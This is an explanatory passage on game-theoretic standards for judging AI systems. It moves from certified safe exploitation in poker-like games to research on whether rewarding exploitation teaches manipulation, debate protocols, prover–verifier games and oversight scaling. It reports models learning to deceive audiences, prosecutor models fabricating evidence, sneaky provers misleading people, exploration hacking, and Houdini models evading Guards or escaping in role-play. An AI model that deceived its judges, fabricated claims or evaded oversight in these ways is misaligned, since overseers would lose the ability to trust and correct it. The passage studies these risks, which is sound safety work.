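The simple mixture gained slightly more than the certified program, but its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget. A best response to a nearly correct opponent tends to be an extreme strategy because it always takes the better action, however small the advantage. Playing that strategy half the time keeps half of its exploitability. The gate lost money overall against three opponents because it kept spending money on inconclusive tests.

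The fixed restricted response came close to the certified program on both measures, so most of the improvement over the mixture comes from the restricted response itself. But the fixed weight did not enforce a limit on exploitability, so the low exploitability was luck. In a smaller test with a weight of 0.7, exploitability reached 0.248.

### Testing the limit with hostile opponents

Li and Huang also tested the program against three kinds of adaptive opponent. One knew the program's strategy and always played a best response to it. Its largest expected gain in any hand was 0.0633, exactly what the certificate allowed at that moment. Without a budget, the same program lost an average of 1.79 a hand to this opponent.

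Another opponent feigned a weakness and then punished the program for exploiting it. The certified program lost an average of 0.009 a hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for the version without a budget. The last kind of opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating.

Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against such opponents across Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice and the five-rank version of Leduc, and found no loss above the certified amount, with a tolerance of 0.005. This mainly tests the software, because an exact best response already gives the largest possible expected loss. An opponent could exceed it only if the program had miscalculated the certificate or played a strategy other than the certified one.

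### What the judge no longer has to know

The certificate limits the expected loss even if the opponent model is completely wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the model. A bad model can make the program miss a gain or lose up to the budget. A judge can therefore let the system model the opponent in any way and needs to check only the resulting strategy. This check requires no more information than an ordinary equilibrium check, which takes milliseconds in these games.

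Ranking two systems that both stay within the loss budget still requires knowledge of the opponent. The judge can use winnings or a fitted model, but both have the problems described earlier. The budget limits the harm from a mistake. In the worst case, the judge rewards a strategy that loses 0.15 chips a hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands.

The system must also play exactly the strategy that the judge certified. A poker program that reads its actions from a table can easily do this. With a language model, the judge would have to certify action frequencies sampled from the model and then have ordinary software draw actions at those frequencies.

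### Where the method gains little

The certified program earned about 18% of what a perfect exploiter would have earned, and nearly all of that came from opponents with isolated blunders. The fixed restricted response did about as well overall, gaining an average of 0.370 against those opponents and 0.017 against opponents with many small deviations.

Small deviations take a long time to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that their program needs about 1,000 observations to recognise that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. Of the 12 opponents with small deviations, the program acted against one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000 when it used a detector better suited to long matches. At 5,000 hands the gate had a higher average gain than the certified program because of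 a single full best response, which earned 0.65 a hand where the certified program earned 0.20.

The detector may be stricter than necessary. In the earlier bluffing example, a bettor who adjusted after only ten observations profited on average, but risked adjusting the wrong way. Since the certificate limits the losses from such errors, a program could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

In the five-rank version of Leduc hold'em, the gain shrank to just 0.008 chips a hand. Li and Huang then tried three opponents with a large blunder that a best response could exploit for at least 1.30 a hand. The program gained nothing from any of them, because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely. It did much better in Liar's Dice, where it gained 0.181 a hand. Its exploitability there never exceeded 0.003 against the scripted opponents, far below its budget of 0.05, so a program can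 evidently exploit some weaknesses at almost no risk.

The biggest obstacle is size, since no-limit hold'em is too large for an exact certificate of exploitability. A trained attacker can't replace the certificate, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability and a limit on losses requires an upper bound. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* offers a possible solution, a search method used during play whose exploitability has a theoretical upper bound. The judge would then have to rely on the assumptions behind the bound instead of measuring the finished strategy. Outside two-player zero-sum games, such a certificate would have to start from the maximin payoff, which can be far too low to be a useful standard.

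### Choosing the budget

Li and Huang set the budget at 0.15 in both versions of Leduc hold'em and 0.05 in Liar's Dice, without deriving either figure. In a test with six opponents, doubling the budget from 0.15 to 0.30 raised the gain from 0.160 to 0.234. A larger budget lets the program exploit opponents more, so a judge can't decide how large the budget should be from the gains alone.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows how little theory helps in choosing a limit on losses in matching pennies. Suppose a player wins 1 by matching the opponent's coin, loses 1 otherwise, and believes that the opponent always shows heads. Choosing heads with probability (1 + λ)/2 earns λ on average if the belief is right and loses λ on average if the opponent always shows tails. The paper proves that no strategy can earn more for the same possible loss. Each extra unit of possible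 gain adds exactly one unit of possible loss, from λ = 0 to λ = 1, so the result doesn't favor any particular value of λ.

In rock-paper-scissors, the trade does get worse beyond a budget of 1/3, but only for that particular opponent. A judge who knew how likely the model was to be right could use that probability as p in the restricted Nash response instead of choosing a budget. If the rock-heavy model has a 75% chance of being right, and the alternative is a worst-case opponent, the best strategy has an exploitability of 1/3. At 60%, the player should not exploit at all. But the judge has to justify the probability, which may be as hard as knowing the opponent.

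A judge without such a probability can start from the largest acceptable loss. If that is 40 chips over an 800-hand match, the limit is 0.05 chips per hand.

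## Whether rewarding exploitation teaches manipulation

A loss budget limits how much a system can lose while it exploits people, but not what it learns about them. Judges use grades to train systems as well as to rank them, and some alignment researchers worry that rewards for exploiting people would produce a system that can manipulate its own judge. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that earns rewards by exploiting people has to learn where they go wrong.
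2. The same knowledge helps it to mislead them.
3. The judge is a person, or a model that learned from people's judgements, and so shares some of their weaknesses.
4. Training on exploitation may therefore make the system better at misleading its judge.

The third step holds only for some weaknesses. Knowing that a poker player folds too often doesn't help a system fool someone who reads a report, but a customer who believes a claim because it came with thirty others may well read reports the same way. The conclusion also concerns only what the system can do. A system that could mislead its judge still needs a reason to, such as a grade that depends on the judge's opinion.

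### The case for avoiding human models

Much of this argument appears in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant. They use "human model" to mean anything in an AI system that represents how people think, act or judge. They imagine an advanced system that designs public transport for a new city. Its designs come with arguments and statistics, and they look good to reviewers. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, the reviewers' approval is good evidence that the designs are good. But if it also knows what reviewers approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good to them.

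Suppose that 60% of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 87% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns to make bad designs convincing and reviewers approve 80% of them, the figure drops to about 63%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but the system has learned how they judge designs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

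They also worry about engineering mistakes. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses its model to manipulate them, so a modest mistake might be enough to produce the second.

Leaving out human models doesn't entirely solve the problem. If engineers keep adjusting a system until its designs pass review, they select for designs that fool the reviewers, even if the system has no model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be weaker because it happens only when somebody revises the system. They also concede that it is hard to say what a useful system should do without referring to what people want, and that even a transport problem contains information about the passengers.

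### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the idea with Garrabrant in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah mainly objects that avoiding human models also means giving up oversight in which people grade a system's reasoning as well as its answers, because a system graded this way will learn about people in order to satisfy them. He thinks such oversight could make AI much safer, and he doubts that a plan with very little human modelling would work.

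He also thinks how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. Feedback on its reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admits he made up that number. The feedback would add almost nothing for a sales or marketing system, because its task already requires knowledge of people.

Shah hopes that good oversight can allow an AI system to model people but prevent it from manipulating them. Garrabrant says that with years of work, people might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. But he sees no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate purposes from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah and Garrabrant disagree largely about how well people will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning, and neither has evidence that would settle the question.

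Their views on rewarding systems for exploiting people are closer than this suggests. Shah would steer AI development towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and a system that earns rewards from customers' mistakes is plainly doing sales. His defence of oversight doesn't justify such rewards either, since people can grade a system's reasoning without rewarding it for profiting from their errors.

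Self-play let Pluribus reach superhuman strength at poker without any human data, and so without a model of human players. A language model can't avoid learning about people this way, because it has already learned about them from enormous amounts of text before any judge grades it. Grading such a model by equilibrium play leaves that knowledge in place and only withholds extra reward for using it on a particular person.

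### Bluffing at equilibrium

Equilibrium play can require deception. In the bluffing game with antes of 50, never bluffing is as exploitable as always bluffing, so training an honest bettor to be less exploitable will teach it to bluff.

The two standards differ in whom the system learns to bluff. Suppose half the opponents are timid and fold to 60% of bets, while the other half are stubborn and fold to 40%. The equilibrium bettor bluffs both groups with half of its losing hands. A bettor rewarded for exploitation learns to recognise which players fold more often, so it bluffs the timid ones with every losing hand and never bluffs the stubborn ones. It bluffs as often overall as the equilibrium bettor but wins more from both groups.

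The victims' beliefs also differ. At equilibrium, the opponent doesn't know which bets are bluffs, but he correctly believes that one third of them are. Against a timid player, half of the exploiting bettor's bets are bluffs, so every fold is a mistake. The bettor's extra profit depends on the player continuing to make that mistake.

Even this protection covers only the people whom the judge counts as players. Suppose two sellers compete for customers, and a seller who lies about its product gets 60% of them if the other is honest. If both are honest or both lie, each gets half. Each seller gets more customers by lying, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to lie. A judge who treats the customers as part of the rules would give a lying seller a perfect grade, even though neither seller gains when both lie and the customers are worse off. To avoid this, the judge has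 to count the customers as players whose losses matter, or prohibit the lie.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in competitions of roughly this kind. The three tasks were writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o-mini, explained their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. They explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

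"Deceptive" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other tasks. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception, and it agreed with a human annotator on 18 of 20 examples for each kind of deception in the table. The results are for the training method that won slightly more often on average, tested on 1,024 products, candidates or articles that the models had not trained on.

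| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Misrepresentations in Llama's sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance, and its social media posts became more accurate.

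El and Zou's abstract makes the tradeoff between performance and honesty look steeper than the full results do. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where the rate went from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

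Comparing two training methods gives a rough test of whether modelling the audience makes a system more deceptive. One method trained the model only to imitate the winning messages, while the other also trained it to predict what each simulated person would think of both messages. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in two models, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. In the version that predicted the audience, harmful content rose more in six of the ten comparisons, rose less or fell further in three, and was equal in one. This is only weak evidence that modelling the audience adds to the harm. Imitation alone increased deception in most cases.

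The simulated audience also affected the result. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies, the models still learned to win. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, so learning to win doesn't automatically make models more deceptive.

People, much like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). El and Zou did not report whether the misleading pitches were the ones that won.

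### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

In a sales pitch, it is sometimes unclear whether a claim is false. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided much of this problem by using records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A language model acts as prosecutor and may use only the evidence listed for the case. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, plays a juror and reports the probability that it would convict. After three exchanges, the prosecutor's reward is essentially

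juror's final probability − juror's initial probability

This is the exploitation standard in a very pure form, since the prosecutor gets nothing for being right.

Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors. With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10%, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterward. They also put more direct pressure on the juror. Fabrication was more common after training with the stubborn juror than after training with one who started at 50%.

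Qwen3-8B also more than doubled its number of fabricated claims across two situations that were not part of the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. These results make El and Zou's main finding more credible, because another group found a much larger effect with a different task and training method. But the juror is again a language model, and human jurors might be harder to fool.

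Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 mock trials to see which strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish between these strategies, so the models had no incentive to prefer honest argument.

Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether individual invented claims were true. As training went on, the models accepted more of them as real evidence, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than outside it. After Wei and colleagues trained them to recognise fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly but still used about as many improper strategies. A judge therefore can't assume that a model that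 can spot false claims won't make them.

Defining the prohibited strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each improper strategy worked better and reduced their number by more than half, but it also made the models less persuasive. The juror's shift grew by only about 27%, compared with about 75% for the smaller model and more than 100% for the larger one without the penalty. Training the models first on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini and then applying the penalty gave the best compromise.

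### Persuasion without special training

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is too late for a judge to keep a system from becoming persuasive by never rewarding it for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, discuss British policy questions with members of the public by text. They prompted the models to persuade by providing information, and they describe no special training.

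The AI models' human rivals included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and earned bonuses for doing well. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

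This advantage seems to come from the length and speed of the AI models' replies rather than from finding each person's weak point. The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. However, Hackenburg and colleagues can't rule out that a long list of claims works because it is more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person.

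The most worrying result for judges is that people could hardly tell when a persuader was being inaccurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A judge who relies on an impression of honesty could have the same problem. Most of the persuasion wore off with time. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But that would be too late to help a judge who has to give a grade at the end of the conversation.

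Withholding rewards for exploitation can't remove the persuasive ability that general-purpose models already have, but it may affect how they use it. Some of the models in these conversations were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so strong persuasion doesn't require a high rate of falsehood. In the mock trials, by contrast, the reward caused the same models to go from one invention per trial to more than six. The better reason to withhold such rewards is therefore to avoid training a habit of fabrication, and this reason applies however persuasive the model already is.

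### From the audience to the judge

None of these experiments tests the fourth step of the argument, that training on exploitation makes a system better at misleading its judge, so that step is an inference from their results. El and Zou measured whether trained models won over customers, and Wei and colleagues measured whether they won over a juror. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political attitudes and donations, though they mention that a misaligned system might use persuasion on the people who audit it.

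The mock trials come closest to a test, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror and later checked the transcripts for fabrications. It became much easier to persuade as a juror, but as an auditor it still identified more than six fabrications per trial. This is probably because the auditor had to compare claims with a list of evidence, while the juror had to decide whether to convict. The prosecutor models also recognised fabrications from later in training more easily, so the training seems to have made the lies bolder rather than subtler.

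That is mildly reassuring, but the auditor could count only the inventions it detected. The result may also change if the auditor's verdict affects the reward. When Wei and colleagues introduced their penalty, the auditor both selected the strategies to penalise and measured the improvement. A prosecutor that had stopped using improper strategies would get the same score as one that had learned to hide them from this auditor. A different auditor, or a person with the evidence list, could distinguish the two.

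How far the transfer extends is also uncertain. Fabrication spread from trials to house sales and nutrition advice, but all three are attempts to persuade someone in conversation. A system that exploits people only by choosing when to bet has learned much less that it could use in a written explanation. However, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which training made language models deceptive in unrelated areas, so a judge can't rule out such transfer in a language model that plays poker.

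A direct experiment would train two copies of the same language model on the same card game, rewarding one for approaching equilibrium and the other for winning chips from people or from programs that imitate them. Both copies would then explain their decisions to a judge who can't see the cards. Researchers who can see the cards would record how often each copy says something false and how often the judge believes it. The rate of false statements would show whether rewarding exploitation had made the model more willing to deceive, and the rate at which the judge believed them would show whether it had made the model better at deceiving. A third copy, rewarded for exploiting scripted players with weaknesses that people don't have, would show whether any reward for exploitation has the same effect or whether the model has to learn about human weaknesses.

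## Oversight methods that are themselves games

A judge who suspects a system of misleading them can train a second system to expose its errors. Some alignment researchers build supervision around a game between such systems and argue that the players will give true answers at equilibrium. They use equilibrium to argue that a system's answers are correct, rather than to measure how well it plays, as a judge would in poker. The judge therefore needs some way to tell whether the players are near equilibrium.

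### Debate

The best-known of these games is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. Neither has to lie, because both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, a debater with a false answer will lose to a good opponent, and both will tell the truth at equilibrium.

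Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with unlimited time but with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves. For any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally. Without an opponent to point out flaws, such a judge could settle only problems in NP.

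Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split the range in half, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second count. After two more splits, she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has only added small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, 100 splits are enough, although the range contains more than 10^30 numbers.

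But Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half to challenge. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy, not a forecast of what real systems will do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning.

Small changes to the rules can also reverse the result. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a simple model in which debaters choose between two answers in turn. They mainly want the judge to pick them, but slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The judge adds up the evidence without considering the debaters' motives. At equilibrium, everyone tells the truth if the number of debaters is even and lies if it is odd. When two debaters disagree, the honest one wins because the true answer is slightly easier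 to support. With three, the answer with two supporters gets more evidence, and the last debater to choose can give the false answer a majority, so perfect play by all three always leads the judge to the wrong answer.

### Debate with limited computing power

When debaters have limited computing power, a liar may have the advantage. Suppose a huge number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Both debaters know that Alice's argument contains an error, but neither can find it, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

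*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in the paper that discusses AlphaZero, avoids the problem. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person might check a few sentences of a contract instead of all of it. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

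*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the debaters don't have to write out most of the argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim. In the example, Bob can give each range a one in ten chance of containing the factor, and Alice earns almost nothing if she can't locate it any better than he can.

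An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. Suppose she argues that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, at least 17 would have to be wrong to change the majority, but if only 50 do, a single error is enough. Alice loses on average with an unstable argument even if it is correct, so the method errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

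*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a simpler protocol on the same condition. Bob either wins the debate by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, or picks one of her subclaims at random to debate further. If Alice falsely claims a majority of 66 studies, one random pick finds a false subclaim at least 26% of the time, and ten picks find one about 95% of the time. The chance shrinks if the subclaims need dividing again. With five levels and a one in four chance at each, Bob needs about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of catching a lie, which is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom of the full argument.

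Honesty is a *dominant strategy* in this protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. Prover-estimator debate gives a weaker guarantee. It protects against a dishonest Alice only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. Li and colleagues argue that training finds dominant strategies more reliably.

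### The debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that a company trains by prover-estimator debate. The agent does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
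2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays that low in use, because the company keeps training the system by debate.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because serious harm would take many bad actions and the company regularly resets the data centre.

The team says the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It wrote the sketch partly to identify what is missing, much of which concerns the first claim.

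### Checking that training reached equilibrium

A debate in ordinary language is far too large a game for anyone to compute an exact best response, so UK AISI splits the first claim into three parts. The first part is that near-equilibrium debaters exist within realistic computing limits, which a mathematical proof could show. The second is that training has converged, which developers can tell when further training brings little improvement. The third is that it has converged near a global equilibrium, and UK AISI has little evidence for this. It cites results about games small enough to write out as tables, but acknowledges that debate is too large for that.

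The team's main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high rewards so that training never reinforces it. The team says this worry is mostly a hunch and gives no evidence for it. One check it suggests is to freeze one debater, Alice, and train the other, Bob, further. If Alice's reward falls sharply, the debaters were not at equilibrium. If it doesn't, the team would count that as evidence against exploration hacking.

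As with the attacks on Go programs, failing to find a weakness is only weak evidence that none exists. If both debaters started from the same model, Bob may share Alice's blind spots.

The mathematics shows how close to equilibrium the debaters must get. Under the conditions of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if, roughly speaking, neither debater can gain more than

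ε / ρ^(d+1)

by changing strategy. Here d is the number of levels in the debate, and ρ measures how sensitive the arguments are to errors. For the claim about 66 of 99 studies, ρ is about 4. To guarantee 95% accuracy, ε has to be 0.01. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the debaters must then be within 0.01/4⁶, or about 0.0000024, of equilibrium, in a game whose final round alone can be worth up to 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training succeeded. In this example, an honest Alice with stable arguments can average at least 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 650,000 debates to measure the average to within that amount. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is a strong opponent, since Alice can do well with false claims if Bob estimates badly.

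The proof also needs checking, because an early preprint of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error.

### When debaters exploit the judge's errors

Reaching equilibrium doesn't help if the judge makes systematic errors. Suppose the judge sides with an honest debater over a liar 90% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the 5% of questions where the judge shares a common misconception. On those questions, a liar beats an honest debater 70% of the time, so both debaters lie at equilibrium. Each still wins half of all debates, and their exploitability is zero because neither could gain by changing strategy, yet every answer they give to those questions is wrong.

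The debaters have solved their game correctly, but its payoffs depend on the judge's verdicts, not the truth, so the safety case's first claim would be true and its second false. UK AISI expects judges' random errors to average out during training and worries only about systematic ones. Because asking people about every debate would be too expensive, it also assumes that a model will imitate the human judges, and this model can add its own errors.

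In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues showed that debate can both help a judge and expose its weaknesses. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. Its errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the dark gap that rules out an 8.

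If debaters have learned one judge's errors, their success with that judge is no longer good evidence that they are right. A developer can have other people rejudge some of the debates, or test the judge on questions with known answers. New judges can reveal errors that only the first judge makes, but not misconceptions they all share. UK AISI adds that good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

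*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments with language models in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. However, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive findings come from tests in which the judge has no access to reference material. Such tests show that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters, but they are weaker evidence that it can help one who reasons less well.

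A correct verdict may not be enough for safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debate protocol can produce true answers without controlling what else the debaters' statements convey.

### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a game to make a model's solutions easier to check. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. Another model, the *prover*, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong solutions when it played a sneaky one. The researchers alternated between training the verifier and the prover.

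Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to have two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could produce. They proved that both properties hold exactly when the players are at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as possible.

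The proof assumes that the prover can learn any strategy, which real language models can't. The researchers also had no guarantee that training would find the equilibrium and aimed only for an approximate local one. They measured soundness by how often the verifier accepted wrong solutions from attackers with limited optimisation. The verifier resisted these attacks better as training went on, but an attacker with more training might still have beaten it.

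Over the course of training, people with limited time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a model to mislead a small verifier therefore also made it better at misleading people, which is direct evidence that this skill can carry over from one judge to another, at least when the training explicitly rewards deception.

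Although its solutions were easier to check, the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. With small, older models, the rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9% of test problems, almost the same as the original solver's 57.0%. A prover trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' scored only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

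A related method has already been used in large-scale training. According to Li and colleagues, developers have trained models for mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

### Rating overseers by their results

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, take a more empirical approach and measure how often overseers win against particular models. In each of their games, a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini*, usually a more capable model that tries to get past it. Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

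probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a chance of about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The curve they fit is flat for models too weak to play the game, then rises, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps.

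| Game | Guard's task | Whose rating rises with ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer among the players | Both, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer | The Guard's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | The Guard's | 9.4% |

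The last column is for a final Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. It assumes that developers can use a chain of models in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next trusted overseer. Every step has to succeed, so if each of four steps had an 85% chance of working, all four would work only 52% of the time. The estimates fall further for stronger systems.

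Debate ranks best because, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. On another set, neither role improved much with capability. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more working backdoors but did not hide them better.

These estimates fall under the exploitation standard because they depend on which models took part. Suppose a Guard wins 90% of its games against each of several equally rated Houdinis. Its rating will be about 380 points above theirs, but that doesn't limit how often it could lose to a Houdini trained to beat it. Engels and colleagues prompted existing models to play the Houdinis, so their results may well make the Guards look safer than they would be against such an opponent.

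A single rating also can't represent a player who loses to weak opponents but beats a strong one. The attackers that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, so any rating based on those games would have predicted that KataGo would beat them easily. In the debate game, Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, so a judge's rating doesn't measure how the judge would do if the debaters cooperated.

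### Choosing what to audit

Overseers also have to decide when and where to look. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the human makes these decisions as a player, in addition to judging other players. Kim and colleagues propose scheduling limited audits with Stackelberg security games, which planners use for patrols. In these games, the attacker knows how likely the defender is to check each target. The targets could be batches of human feedback in the training data or areas of use such as medicine, law and coding. A third proposal uses the same model to decide which AI system should handle which task.

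Kim and colleagues don't expect real attackers to know the whole schedule. They call the assumption that attackers do know it a conservative design principle, because a schedule that works when some of it leaks should also work when less of it does. But the patrol experiments showed that assuming a perfectly rational attacker isn't always cautious. An auditor can at least treat the game as zero-sum, with an attacker who aims to cause as much damage as possible, which ensures that the attacker's mistakes do no extra harm.

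The auditor still has to estimate the damage from each kind of failure, which Kim and colleagues consider a central difficulty. They add that people who supply training data may collude and that many AI tasks combine several steps, so the risks may not divide neatly into separate targets.

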